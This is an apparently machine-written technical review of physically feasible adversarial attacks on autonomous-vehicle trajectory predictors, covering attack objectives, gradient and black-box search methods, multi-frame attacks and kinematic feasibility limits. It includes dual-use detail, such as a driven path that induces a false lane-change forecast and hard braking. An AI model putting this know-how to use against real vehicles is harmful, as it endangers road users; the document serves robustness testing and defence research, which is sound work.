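# Physically feasible adversarial perturbation of vehicle trajectories, and its use in training robust trajectory predictors

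## Trajectory prediction and adversarial examples

Trajectory prediction means forecasting where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds from how they moved over the last few. An autonomous vehicle (AV) does this with a model called a trajectory predictor and plans its own path around the forecast. Adversarial perturbation is a way to test a predictor and, in some studies, to train it. The tester slightly changes the recorded motion of one vehicle, choosing the change that makes the forecast as wrong as possible. The test is meaningful only if the changed motion is physically feasible, meaning that a real vehicle could have driven it, but researchers disagree about what feasibility should require.

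In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) presented what they call the first attack on AV trajectory prediction that takes real-world constraints into account. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) followed later that year with *AdvDO*. Both groups tested predictors from 2019 to 2021, so these early results are for models that are now at least five years old.

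### What a predictor receives and returns

*Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic et al., 2020) describes the driving dataset nuScenes as 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long and sampled twice a second, with a detailed map. A predictor usually receives each road user's last 4 positions, counted as 2 seconds of history, and forecasts the next 12, which cover 6 seconds.

Cao and colleagues write the history as X = (X^(−H+1), …, X^0) and the future as Y = (Y^1, …, Y^T), with H = 4 and T = 12 for nuScenes. Each X^t holds the states of all road users at time t, which consist of their positions and any other context the model uses. The predictor P returns a forecast Ŷ = P(X), and training pushes Ŷ towards Y. Four positions yield only three estimates of velocity, two of acceleration and one of jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and the model has to predict from these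 whether a car is about to turn.

Other datasets use different history and prediction lengths. Zhang and colleagues also use ApolloScape, which covers urban traffic at the same sampling rate as nuScenes, with 6 input and 6 output steps, and NGSIM, which covers highway traffic at five samples a second, with 15 input and 25 output steps. Papers on newer models often report results on Argoverse, where the task is to predict 3 seconds of motion from 2 seconds of history.

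The AV repeats the forecast at every time step and passes it to the planner, the module that chooses the AV's own path and speed. If a neighbouring car's forecast path crosses the AV's planned path, the planner must respond. According to Zhang and colleagues, Baidu Apollo's open-source planning code tries to stop the AV before the crossing point and let the other car through. A false forecast can therefore directly cause hard braking. It can also be harmless, because a new forecast follows a moment later. In the closed-loop simulations of Cao and colleagues, the planner replans every 0.5 seconds. Some attacks therefore target several consecutive forecasts.

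### The predictors under test

Six predictors recur in the experiments. *GRIP++* (Li, Ying and Chuah, 2019) represents traffic as a graph, with road users as nodes and edges between those close together. It takes in past coordinates and predicts the trajectories of all road users in the scene at once. It ranked first on the ApolloScape trajectory competition leaderboard in October 2019.

Kamra, Trivedi and colleagues (2020) present the FQA model in *Multi-agent Trajectory Prediction with Fuzzy Query Attention*. The model first projects a road user forward at the velocity given by its last two positions, then adds a learned correction for that road user's intent and for the influence of others.

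GRIP++ and FQA each return a single path per road user. Trajectron++ returns a probability distribution over paths, which Salzmann and colleagues consider more useful to a planner because its spread shows where caution is needed. Its network outputs control inputs (acceleration and steering rate), and a simple vehicle model converts them into positions, so a car could drive every forecast path. The vehicle model constrains only the output, so Trajectron++ will return a drivable forecast even when the input history is physically impossible.

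*AgentFormer* (Yuan, Weng and colleagues, 2021) represents all road users at all time steps as one long sequence and feeds it to a transformer, the network design behind most language models. One car's position a second ago can then directly affect the forecast for another car.

*Social GAN* (Gupta, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) is an older model that generates several plausible futures for pedestrians from the same history. It is a generative adversarial network, where "adversarial" refers to a second network that classifies paths as real or generated, not to perturbed inputs. *ADAPT* (Aydemir, Akan and Güney, 2023), the newest of the six, is a small network that forecasts all road users together by predicting their endpoints first and then filling in the paths.

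Zhang and colleagues attacked GRIP++, FQA and Trajectron++, while Cao and colleagues attacked Trajectron++ and AgentFormer.

### Measuring the error

Two distances do most of the work. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between predicted and true position, averaged over all T steps of the forecast. Final displacement error (FDE) is the same distance at the last step only:

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖,  FDE = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖

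Suppose a forecast drifts from the true path by another half metre at each of 12 steps. FDE is then 6 metres and ADE is 3.25. Neither number records direction, so a forecast that runs 2 metres too far ahead scores the same as one that lands 2 metres to the side, in the next lane. (Yuan and colleagues print both formulas with squared distances but label results in metres, so plain distances are presumably what they computed.)

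When a model returns several paths, "best of K" scoring counts only the one closest to the truth, where K is the number of paths. This is because a driver at a junction may turn or go straight on, and it seems unfair to penalize a model that forecast both for the option the driver did not take. The score depends heavily on K. On nuScenes, Yuan and colleagues report for AgentFormer an ADE of 1.86 metres and an FDE of 3.89 metres with 5 paths, and 1.45 and 2.86 metres with 10. A planner cannot select a path this way, because it does not know in advance which one will be closest to the truth.

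The scoring rule matters even more in adversarial tests, because a single good path among K can give a good score to a forecast that is otherwise badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with Trajectron++ by scoring only its most probable path. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) design their attack to raise the average error over all K paths. Errors under attack are therefore hard to compare across papers unless the papers use the same rule.

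The miss rate counts failures regardless of their size. Aydemir and colleagues count a forecast as a miss when the best of its K endpoints is more than 2 metres from the true one. They report a miss rate of 1% on the Interaction dataset, compared with 5% for the best earlier model. Cao and colleagues use the miss rate from the nuScenes prediction challenge, which is not comparable with the Interaction figure. They also report the off-road rate, the share of predicted paths that leave the drivable area. Computing it requires a map but not the vehicle's actual trajectory.

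Predictors make large errors even without an attack, and perturbations add to them. In tests by Cao and colleagues, AgentFormer with map input had an FDE of 3.81 metres, roughly the width of a lane, on unperturbed nuScenes histories. Its miss rate was 28.2% and its off-road rate was 4.7%.

### From images to trajectories

An adversarial example is a genuine input with a small change added, chosen to make the model's output wrong. For a trajectory predictor, the genuine input is the recorded history X. The perturbation δ alters the history of one vehicle, the target vehicle, and the attack searches a permitted set C for a δ that drives the forecast P(X + δ) away from the true trajectory.

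Adversarial examples come from image classification, but a trajectory predictor has far fewer inputs to perturb. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and an attacker can slightly change any of them. The nuScenes history of one vehicle contains only eight numbers, two coordinates for each of four positions. An attacker can search such a small space well without access to the model's internals. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks with and without this access performed about equally, which they attributed to the small, tightly limited search space.

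The tester also has to decide how large an error counts as a successful attack, because a forecast can be wrong by 10 centimetres or by 10 metres, whereas a classifier's label either changes or doesn't. Zhang and colleagues use an average deviation of half a lane's width, about 1.85 metres, because the end of the forecast then probably lies in another lane and the AV may act differently.

The biggest difference from adversarial images is that a car must be able to drive the perturbed trajectory. Any grid of pixel values is a possible image, but no car could follow most sequences of positions. Even a displacement that looks tiny on a map can imply motion that no vehicle could carry out. With samples half a second apart, moving one position by 1 metre along the road changes the velocity estimates on either side of it by 2 m/s each, and the acceleration estimate between them by 8 m/s², about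 what an emergency stop demands.

Altering a car's past trajectory may also change what it indicates about the car's next move. A picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a cat, but a car that took another path may really be about to do something else, in which case a changed forecast is not a mistake. Cao and colleagues point out that after a large alteration, one cannot tell a weakness of the model from a sensible response to different evidence. Keeping the perturbation small reduces this ambiguity but does not remove it.

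### Who would drive such a path

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can know and do. In the threat model used in this literature, the attacker controls an ordinary car near the AV. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the attacker picks a period of a few seconds ahead, estimates how the surrounding traffic will move during it, computes a misleading path and drives exactly along it, possibly using software to steer.

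In one case, a car travels alongside the AV and keeps to its lane. The attack perturbs the car's trajectory by at most 0.5 metres over 3 seconds, with the aim of shifting the forecast to the left. The average sideways error of the GRIP++ forecasts rises from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, enough for the forecast path to cross the AV's. Apollo's planning logic responds to this falsely predicted lane change by braking at up to 12 m/s², which is more than the AV software allows in normal driving and puts anyone following closely at risk. The attack was also reproduced on Apollo 6.0 in a driving simulator.

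A white-box attacker has all the predictor's parameters and can use its gradients to find which change to the path would raise the error fastest, whereas a black-box attacker can only submit histories and read the forecasts. Cao and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who also knows the past and future paths of everyone in the scene. They justify this by Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. An attack under these assumptions shows what a powerful adversary could do and gives designers of defences a demanding test.

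A real attack would have to meet demanding requirements, though some are less strict than they look. Access to the model's parameters seems not to be essential. Black-box attacks gave strong results, and Zhang and colleagues found that about 90% of perturbations computed against one model also raised the error of another, so an attacker could practise on a substitute. The attacker also does not need to predict the surrounding traffic well. When the team removed half or all of the other road users from the ApolloScape scenes, the error under attack appeared unaffected. The need to drive a computed path to within a few decimetres is a more serious obstacle, and both 2022 groups used simulation for their demonstrations involving an AV's planner.

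A different family of attacks falsifies what the AV's sensors report. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies that disrupted object detection, tracking and lane detection by tampering with sensor signals or adding physical patches. Such an attack can make the path the AV records differ from the path the car drives. For example, the AV's tracker may show a parked car swerving, and this false track need not be physically possible as long as it passes any plausibility checks the tracker applies. In the threat model used here, the sensors work correctly and the vehicle really is where the AV observes it. Better sensors therefore would not prevent the attack, and the attacker can only use trajectories a car can drive.

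Adversarial tests would be worth running even if nobody attacked an AV this way. Benchmarks average over recorded driving, most of which is smooth, so a predictor can score well and still fail badly on a slightly unusual history. Adversarial search looks for such histories. Zhang and colleagues observe that their adversarial trajectories often change speed or acceleration, and that a small fraction of ordinary recorded trajectories do the same and are indistinguishable from them. They conclude that the attack can find "the worst but realistic cases of prediction". Schumann and colleagues likewise present adversarial trajectories mainly as a way to evaluate a model's reliability before it is used in real traffic.

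The second justification is stronger but also limited, because the search finds failures without measuring how often they occur. A car may be able to follow a path that hardly any driver would choose, so error under attack does not estimate error on the road. Both justifications require the perturbed path to be feasible, since neither an attacker nor an unlucky driver can produce an impossible one.

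Adversarial training makes the same search part of the learning process. For each training example, an inner step searches for the permitted perturbation that raises the prediction loss L the most, and an outer step adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss on that perturbed example. The objective is min_θ E[ max_(δ∈C) L(P_θ(X + δ), Y) ], where E is the average over the training data and C is the set of perturbations that the feasibility constraints allow.

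## What an attack tries to achieve and how the perturbation is found

To search for a harmful perturbation, a tester needs a quantity to maximise or minimise. The obvious choice is prediction error. ADE and FDE attacks maximise the average and final displacement error, respectively, but neither specifies where the wrong forecast should go.

### Choosing where the forecast goes

Zhang and colleagues add four objectives that count error in one direction only: left, right, forward or back. If eₜ is the unit vector in the chosen direction at step t, the deviation is

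D = (1/T) Σₜ (ŷₜ − yₜ) · eₜ

The dot product keeps only the part of the error that lies along eₜ. "Forward" at each step means the direction from the car's true position to its next one. Unlike ADE, D has a sign, so errors to the left and right cancel out. On unperturbed ApolloScape trajectories, GRIP++ has an ADE of 1.97 metres but an average leftward deviation of about −1 centimetre, so its errors are large but nearly balanced between left and right. An attack that maximises D to the left raises the leftward deviation to 2.65 metres.

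A targeted attack goes further and picks the whole path that the predictor should output. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, minimise

J = Σₜ wₜ ‖ŷₜ − gₜ‖

where gₜ is the attacker's chosen position at step t. The weights wₜ add up to 1 and grow towards the end of the forecast, because where the car seems to be heading usually matters more than how it gets there. They tested GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on 100 scenes each from nuScenes and ApolloScape, with a displacement limit of 1 metre and bounds on speed and acceleration. The chosen paths lay 0.9 to 2.7 metres from the true futures on average, and the forecasts came within 0.03 to 0.28 metres of them.

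The attack gives precise control, but only over fairly modest changes. When the chosen path required a much higher speed than the history showed, the attack fell short unless the attacker loosened the physical limits. The absolute errors also call for some caution, because Tan and colleagues report a clean error of 1.3 centimetres for GRIP++ on ApolloScape, while Zhang and colleagues report nearly 2 metres. The two set-ups must differ in some way.

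The attacker can also try to make the AV foresee a collision that will not happen. Schumann and colleagues write this objective as

(1/K) Σₖ minₜ ‖ŷₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ − aₜ‖

where aₜ is the AV's own true position at step t and k runs over the K predicted paths. Minimising it pulls each predicted path towards the AV at the moment when the two are closest. (They also propose the reverse, an attack that conceals a collision the attacker intends.) False collisions turned out to be hard to produce. In their tests on left turns at a junction, the share of Trajectron++ forecasts that collided with the AV rose only from 1.5% to 2.0%, even when they let the perturbation move positions by up to 0.9 metres with no check that a car could drive the result.

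### Why a large error can be harmless

Suppose a car travels beside the AV in the next lane, and the forecast places it 6 metres too far along that lane at every step. ADE is 6 metres, but the AV has no reason to react because the forecast path stays clear of its own. Now suppose the forecast drifts steadily towards the AV's lane, with a sideways error that averages 1.85 metres over six steps and reaches 3.2 metres at the last step. The car appears to be changing lanes, so the AV may brake. The same drift away from the AV would give the same ADE but would not make the AV brake.

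Tan and colleagues argue against untargeted attacks because a path that maximises the error may simply point into an empty lane. In left-turn tests by Schumann and colleagues, an ADE attack on recorded positions raised the average error from 0.12 to 4.05 metres, but the share of forecasts that collided with the AV fell from 1.5% to 0.7%. No car could have driven those perturbed histories, but the result still shows that a search for maximum error can lead away from the outcome an attacker would want.

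The half-lane threshold of 1.85 metres is only a rule of thumb. The false lane change had an average sideways error of only 1.27 metres, yet it made Apollo's planning logic brake hard because the forecast path crossed the AV's path. Cao and colleagues therefore also report errors weighted by how strongly the planner's cost responds to each forecast, so a mistake about a car the AV can ignore gets little weight.

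Most predictors use the motion of each road user to forecast the others, so perturbing the history of one vehicle, the target, can also change the forecast for a car that drove normally. In an example from Cao and colleagues, the perturbed path of one vehicle makes the predictor forecast a left turn for another car that is about to turn right. They measured the two effects separately and found the target's own forecast much easier to corrupt. For the other vehicles, ADE under attack was 2.03 metres with AgentFormer and 1.98 with Trajectron++, not far above the 1.83 and 1.88 metres that the map-equipped versions score on clean data. The target's history feeds directly into its own forecast but affects the others only through the part of the model that represents interaction.

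### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks with access to the model use projected gradient descent (PGD). A toy predictor shows how it works. The predictor continues the motion between the last two observed positions in a straight line for 12 steps, which is roughly how FQA begins its forecast, and the attacker tries to push the forecast to the left. If the leftward shifts of the last position and the one before it are δ₀ and δ₋₁, the forecast at step k moves left by δ₀ + k(δ₀ − δ₋₁), and the average over the 12 steps is 7.5δ₀ − 6.5δ₋₁.

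1. *Start.* Schumann and colleagues begin with no perturbation at all, Zhang and colleagues with a random one. Take zero here.
2. *Gradient.* Run the predictor on X + δ, compute the loss L (the objective with its sign reversed, so that a lower loss means more error) and differentiate it with respect to δ. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the model's parameters, but here they stay fixed and the input changes. In the toy case, the deviation grows by 7.5 for each unit of δ₀ and shrinks by 6.5 for each unit of δ₋₁.
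3. *Update.* Take a small step downhill, δ̂ = δ − α∇L. With a step size α of 0.01, the last position moves 7.5 centimetres to the left and the one before it 6.5 centimetres to the right. The forecast has already shifted by almost a metre on average.
4. *Return to the permitted set.* Replace δ̂ with the nearest permitted perturbation, δ = argmin_(v∈C) ‖v − δ̂‖. If the only rule is a displacement limit of 0.5 metres, nothing happens until the seventh round, when δ₀ would reach 52.5 centimetres and the projection cuts it back to 50.

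Then the cycle repeats from the second step. The gradient is constant in the toy example, but a neural network's gradient changes with δ, so the steps have to be small and numerous. Zhang and colleagues run 100 steps and keep the best perturbation found, while Cao and colleagues run 30. When the permitted set also involves speed and acceleration, the nearest permitted point is hard to compute, so Zhang and colleagues' search attack shrinks the perturbation until it is permitted. PGD can also settle on a perturbation where no small change increases the model's error, even though a different perturbation would produce a larger error. The error it finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst case.

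The toy example also shows why such small displacements lead to large prediction errors. Shifting the last position 13 centimetres to the left and the previous one 13 centimetres to the right causes an average error of 1.85 metres, because the predictor multiplies a small error in velocity by the length of the forecast.

Computing a path this way may take longer than an attacker in traffic has. Tan and colleagues needed 13 to 162 seconds per trajectory for 100 iterations with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate. Ten iterations took 4 to 39 seconds and left the forecasts 0.08 to 0.36 metres from the chosen path. Tan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could compute a library of paths in advance.

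However, the driver need not follow the perturbed path exactly. When random noise of up to 2% of the average distance between positions (10 centimetres at 36 km/h and two samples a second) was added to the perturbed histories, the forecasts stayed within 0.10 to 0.51 metres of the chosen path. Adding the same noise to unperturbed histories left the forecasts 1.0 to 2.3 metres from that path, so random wobbling alone does not have the same effect.

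### When the predictor itself is random

Gradients become less reliable when the predictor draws random numbers. AgentFormer, for instance, turns the history into the mean and spread of a normal distribution, draws a "latent code" from it, and computes a path from the history and the code together. Different codes give different paths. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, write the straightforward attack on such a model as

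max_(δ∈C) min_k ‖P(X + δ, Z⁽ᵏ⁾) − Y‖²

where Z⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th code drawn. The attack has to push away even the best of the K paths.

Two runs with the same δ now return different losses and gradients because each run draws new codes. A step that increases the error for one set of codes may reduce it for the next. Taking the minimum over paths makes this worse, because only the path closest to the truth contributes to the gradient, and that path can change between draws. PGD then fails to increase the error steadily, and a tester may wrongly conclude from the weak search that the model is robust. Averaging over many paths steadies the gradient, and Schumann and colleagues do this in their tests with 100 paths per scene. For adversarial training, Cao, Xu and colleagues remove the randomness by using the mean code instead of a draw.

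### Searching without gradients

Particle swarm optimisation is a black-box method, so unlike PGD it doesn't need the parameters of the model or of a substitute. It keeps a group of candidate perturbations, called particles, and scores each with the chosen objective. Each particle then keeps moving in its previous direction while being pulled, by separate random amounts, towards the best point it has found so far and the best point any particle has found. Zhang and colleagues use 10 particles for 100 rounds, or about 1,000 candidates in total.

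Schumann and colleagues say that gradient-free searches may be slow and unreliable. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, particle swarm optimization performed as well as projected gradient descent (PGD), but it needed larger perturbations because, without a gradient, it also moves positions that contribute nothing to the attack.

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest perturbation that pushes the forecast error past a set threshold, whereas PGD and the swarm look for the largest error within a fixed limit on the perturbation. The attacker chooses the threshold, such as 2 metres of sideways deviation, 3 metres forward or back, or an ADE of 7.5 metres on nuScenes and 3.5 metres on ApolloScape. Each candidate history then gets a yes-or-no result for whether its forecast error exceeds the threshold.

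The search starts from a random perturbation that gets a yes, usually a large one, and walks back towards the original trajectory along the boundary between yes and no. Each round has two moves. The first is a random sidestep at right angles to the line leading back to the original, which leaves the distance to it about the same and helps the search get out of dead ends. The second is a short step straight towards the original. If a move turns the answer into a no, the algorithm tries again with a smaller step, and it stops when the forward steps have become negligible. In one example on ApolloScape the perturbation measure fell from 9.48 metres to 1.20 after 24 queries and to 0.29 after 2,007. (The stated budget is 1,000 queries per scene, so this example overran it. The measure is a mean squared error, which the paper gives in metres.)

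Li and colleagues call the method "decision-based", a term from image classification for attacks that use only the predicted label. The term fits only loosely here, because the attacker must compare the full predicted path with the true future to work out each yes or no. The swarm uses the same information, so although the new method uses a cruder signal, it does not make the attack possible against a system that reveals less. A production AV would not normally show its forecasts to a neighbouring driver at all.

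In tests on GRIP++ and Trajectron++, 76% to 81% of attempts to fake a manoeuvre succeeded against models without a map, and 41% succeeded against Trajectron++ with a map. An attempt counted as a success only if the perturbed trajectory passed the threshold and satisfied a model of vehicle dynamics. The search does not enforce vehicle dynamics. Li and colleagues argue that staying close to a real trajectory keeps the result realistic, but closeness does not guarantee this, so the claim that a car could drive these paths rests on the separate dynamics check.

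ADE rose by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2, with perturbations between 0.12 and 0.45 on the same measure. Those factors depend heavily on the thresholds, because the search stops maximizing the error once the error exceeds them. For Trajectron++ with a map on nuScenes, the average error under attack was 4.05 metres against a threshold of 7.5, so the search must have failed to reach the threshold in many scenes.

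Li and colleagues also report that DTP-Attack beat particle swarm search. They first ran DTP-Attack to find the perturbation size it needed, then limited the swarm to that size. This gives both methods the same space to search, but it tests the swarm at a size where DTP-Attack had already succeeded.

### Misleading several forecasts in a row

The simplest attack, called single-frame, perturbs one history to make one forecast wrong, but the AV's next forecast may correct the error. A multi-frame attack therefore maximises the average error over M successive forecasts. Each forecast uses a history of H positions, and these histories overlap, so the attacker must choose one continuous path of H + M − 1 positions. On ApolloScape, where H = 6, attacking every forecast for 3 seconds means M = 6, so the attacker perturbs 11 positions instead of the 6 needed for a single forecast.

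Fooling several forecasts in a row is harder than fooling one, even though the attacker can move more positions. Each position appears in several histories, first as the newest point and then as an older one, so a shift that helps fool one forecast may hurt the attack on another. With the toy predictor, a flick to the right and back to the left can fool a single forecast. To fool each further forecast in the same way, the car must move left by another 26 centimetres. Six forecasts in a row would take 1.6 metres of leftward travel, but a displacement limit of 0.5 metres to either side leaves room for only 1 metre.

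The measurements of Zhang and colleagues on ApolloScape show the cost:

| | Single forecast | All forecasts for 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in ADE | 239% | 142% |
| Increase in FDE | 206% | 127% |
| Average sideways deviation | 2.49 m | 0.95 m |
| Average deviation forward or back | 6.31 m | 1.55 m |
| Deviations above 1.85 m | 53.6% | 22% |

The longer attack can be just as dangerous despite its lower average, because a planner can act on a false forecast that lasts only a moment. In the false lane change, the forecast path crossed the AV's path in only the first three time frames, which was enough to make the AV brake hard.

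Cao and colleagues simulated attacks on two planners, one rule-based and one that optimises the AV's motion under a vehicle model. When the AV followed a single 6-second plan without updating it, attacks caused collisions in 26 of 150 scenes with the rule-based planner and in 10 with the optimising planner. When the AV replanned every half second and the attack had to mislead six successive forecasts, the numbers fell to 12 and 7. In both cases the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and could not brake or swerve to avoid the AV, so some of these collisions might not have happened in real traffic.

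## Feasibility as limits on position, speed and acceleration

An attack that searches a permitted set C needs a rule for what belongs in it. The most common rule is a displacement limit, the maximum distance between a perturbed position and the recorded one. Zhang and colleagues set it at 1 metre by default. Urban lanes in their datasets are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane has about a metre of room on each side. In *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) make the same calculation for a 3.5-metre lane and get 0.9 metres.

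Zhang and colleagues intend the one-metre limit to rule out reckless driving, because a car within a metre of its recorded path is still doing roughly what it did before. They also use it to control how noticeable the attack is. Lane width justifies the limit only for a car near the middle of its lane, since a car already 40 centimetres left of centre would cross the line if it moved another metre left. Lane width also doesn't justify forbidding a car from being 2 metres further along the same path.

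Schumann and colleagues therefore compare two ways of measuring displacement. One takes the distance to the recorded position at the same moment. The other takes the distance to the nearest point of the recorded path, which limits how far the car can stray sideways but lets it run early or late. In a left turn, a car that arrives too early or too late may no longer be able to finish the turn safely, so a third version also applies the same-moment limit at the last observed position. To keep the displacement d below a limit d_max, they add a penalty −ln(d_max − d) to the attack's loss, which grows without bound as d approaches d_max. If a gradient step would exceed the limit, they halve the step until it stays within it.

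### What a small displacement does to acceleration

A displacement limit looks at each position separately, whereas acceleration depends on how neighbouring positions fit together. From three successive positions p₋, p₀ and p₊, sampled Δt apart, the usual estimate is

a = (p₊ − 2p₀ + p₋) / Δt²

Moving only p₀ by a distance d changes this estimate by 2d/Δt². If the neighbours move by the same distance in the opposite direction, the change doubles to 4d/Δt². Attacks tend to produce such zigzags, as in the earlier toy-predictor example.

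| Time between positions | One position moved 0.2 m | Alternating shifts of 0.2 m | Alternating shifts of 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s (nuScenes, ApolloScape) | 1.6 m/s² | 3.2 m/s² | 16 m/s² |
| 0.2 s (NGSIM) | 10 m/s² | 20 m/s² | 100 m/s² |
| 0.1 s (Apollo 6.0's predictor) | 40 m/s² | 80 m/s² | 400 m/s² |

A 20-centimetre shift thus implies an acceleration comparable to gentle braking at nuScenes's sampling rate, but about four times the acceleration of gravity at Apollo's. A 1-metre limit allows undrivable histories at every sampling rate in the table.

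Schumann and colleagues saw this in their left-turn tests, which use positions 0.1 seconds apart. Their attacks on positions stayed within the 0.9-metre limit and moved the positions by only 12 to 20 centimetres on average. Yet the perturbed histories had an average acceleration of 36 to 56 m/s², compared with 0.5 m/s² in the recordings. Their average curvature was at least 20 per metre, equivalent to a turning radius of 5 centimetres or less.

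Coarse sampling makes the implied accelerations smaller, but it also hides peaks in the acceleration. The estimate above is a weighted average of the true acceleration over the interval from p₋ to p₊, which lasts one second in nuScenes. If the positions are exact, the car's peak acceleration is at least as high as the estimate and may be much higher. A check on sparse positions can therefore show that a history is undrivable but not that a car could drive it. Cao and colleagues make a similar point about sparse sampling, and AdvDO, their attack on control inputs, first reconstructs a denser trajectory.

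### The search attack

Zhang and colleagues' search attack keeps the displacement limit and adds limits on five quantities: speed, longitudinal and lateral acceleration (along and across the direction of travel), and longitudinal and lateral jerk. For each quantity, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ over all trajectories in the test data and require every perturbed value to lie within μ ± 3σ. They also checked by hand that the limits were physically reasonable. When applying the limits, they include three recorded positions on either side of the perturbed stretch, so the car cannot jump onto or off the perturbed path.

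Zhang and colleagues list these limits in their supplement:

| | ApolloScape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 21.1 | 20.8 | 17.2 |
| Longitudinal acceleration (m/s²) | 9.91 | 1.46 | 2.55 |
| Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | 1.91 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Longitudinal jerk (m/s³) | 16.84 | 1.96 | 3.91 |
| Lateral jerk (m/s³) | 3.15 | 0.93 | 1.07 |

ApolloScape and nuScenes both cover urban traffic at two samples a second, but the longitudinal limits for ApolloScape are about four times as high. City drivers probably don't differ that much, so some of the gap may come from how the two datasets were recorded and processed. The higher limits allow the attacker a wider range of perturbations on ApolloScape, which makes errors under attack hard to compare between datasets.

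On nuScenes, the jerk limits restrict the attack far more than the displacement limit does. Moving one position by d changes the jerk estimate by up to 3d/Δt³, which is 24d at half-second sampling. If a car is driving straight at constant speed, a single position can move sideways by only 4.5 centimetres before it exceeds the lateral jerk limit. A smooth bulge over the four positions of a history can be larger, with sideways shifts of about 13, 27, 27 and 13 centimetres just within the limit. All of these shifts are well below the 1-metre displacement limit. On ApolloScape, by contrast, a single position can move forward by 70 centimetres.

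If a perturbation δ breaks any limit, the search attack multiplies the whole of it by

θ = max { θ ∈ [0, 1] : X + θδ meets every limit }

This scaling is easy to compute and guarantees a compliant history, but a violation at one step shrinks the perturbation at every step. Suppose the attack pushes the third position of the bulge just described out by another 20 centimetres. The lateral jerk rises to 5.9 m/s³, so θ has to be 0.18, and the four shifts shrink to about 2, 5, 9 and 2 centimetres. Removing only the extra 20 centimetres would have met the limit and left the rest of the bulge intact. Random starting perturbations are usually jagged, so the scaling shrinks them from the start.

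A limit of three standard deviations excludes some of the data it was calculated from. If a recorded history already lies outside the limit, it leaves no room for perturbation, and even θ = 0 may not comply. Zhang and colleagues assume a normal distribution and state that 99.9% of the data falls within the range, but the correct figure for a normal distribution is 99.7%. Real accelerations have longer tails than a normal distribution, so the true share may differ from both figures.

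### Can recorded driving set the limits?

Cao and colleagues argue that dataset statistics are too coarse to show what a vehicle can do, because the maximum acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², while a top sports car reaches only about 10 m/s². But the limit Zhang and colleagues published for nuScenes is 2.55 m/s², which any car can reach.

Both numbers can be right, because 20 m/s² is the maximum and 2.55 m/s² is three standard deviations from the mean. If the mean is near zero, one standard deviation is about 0.85 m/s², and the maximum is more than 23 standard deviations above the mean. Zhang and colleagues chose their rule partly to exclude such outliers.

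Independent measurements fit this explanation. *trajdata* (Ivanovic, Song and colleagues, 2023) converts eight datasets to a common format and compares them. Accelerations above 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²), which the paper counts as harsh, made up less than 1% of vehicle data. But nuScenes was among the three datasets with the most harsh events, which the paper links to the long tails of its acceleration distribution. Most nuScenes accelerations are therefore modest, but a few are extreme, and these could include the values Cao and colleagues cite.

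The sports-car comparison therefore doesn't show that the published nuScenes limit is too loose. It is a stronger objection to the ApolloScape limit of 9.91 m/s², which is about the acceleration Cao and colleagues attribute to a top sports car. They also say that the original attack used incorrect limits but don't list them, so it is unclear whether their own runs used the published values.

Measurement error still matters, because it raises the standard deviation as well as the maximum. An error of 5 centimetres in one recorded position changes the acceleration estimate by 0.4 m/s² when positions are sampled every 0.5 seconds, and by 10 m/s² when they are sampled every 0.1 seconds. Limits computed from noisy data therefore get looser as sampling gets finer, even if the cars drive the same way.

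This may help explain an odd result in the tests by Schumann and colleagues. They also ran the search attack, and accelerations in its perturbed histories averaged 36 to 49 m/s², not much lower than when they limited displacement alone. These averages seem too high for limits set at three standard deviations of data that average 0.5 m/s². The team smoothed the original coordinates because they were noisy, so limits computed before smoothing could have been very loose. Or the team may have enforced the limits differently.

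Recorded trajectories have other faults. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) write in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* that most earlier motion datasets used the output of the recording vehicle's perception system as ground truth. They warn that such tracks can contain large errors and lack kinematic consistency, meaning that positions and speeds don't match over time. They instead labeled the Waymo recordings automatically with offline algorithms.

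Timestamps can be wrong as well. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 22.8% of trajectories in the first Argoverse dataset depart from the nominal sampling rate. Some labelled as 5 seconds long last up to 25.6 seconds. Acceleration computed from positions is inversely proportional to the square of the time step, so treating a 25.6-second trajectory as 5 seconds long would overstate its accelerations about 26-fold. The same paper finds that Waymo has the lowest rate of physically infeasible tracks for road users other than the recording vehicle, after excluding data that Waymo marks as invalid.

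Even error-free recordings would show how people usually drive, not what a car can do. A limit of 2.55 m/s² excludes emergency braking, which can be about three times as hard in an ordinary car. The limit is reasonable for finding perturbed histories that look like ordinary traffic, but it is a drawback when testing whether a predictor copes with everything a nearby driver could do.

Cao and colleagues also object that the search attack limits how fast the car's heading changes when it should limit curvature, which depends directly on the steering angle. Zhang and colleagues' published list of limits has lateral acceleration instead of heading change, but the objection applies to both. If v is speed and κ is curvature, heading changes at a rate of vκ and lateral acceleration is v²κ, so at low speed both stay small even in an impossibly tight turn.

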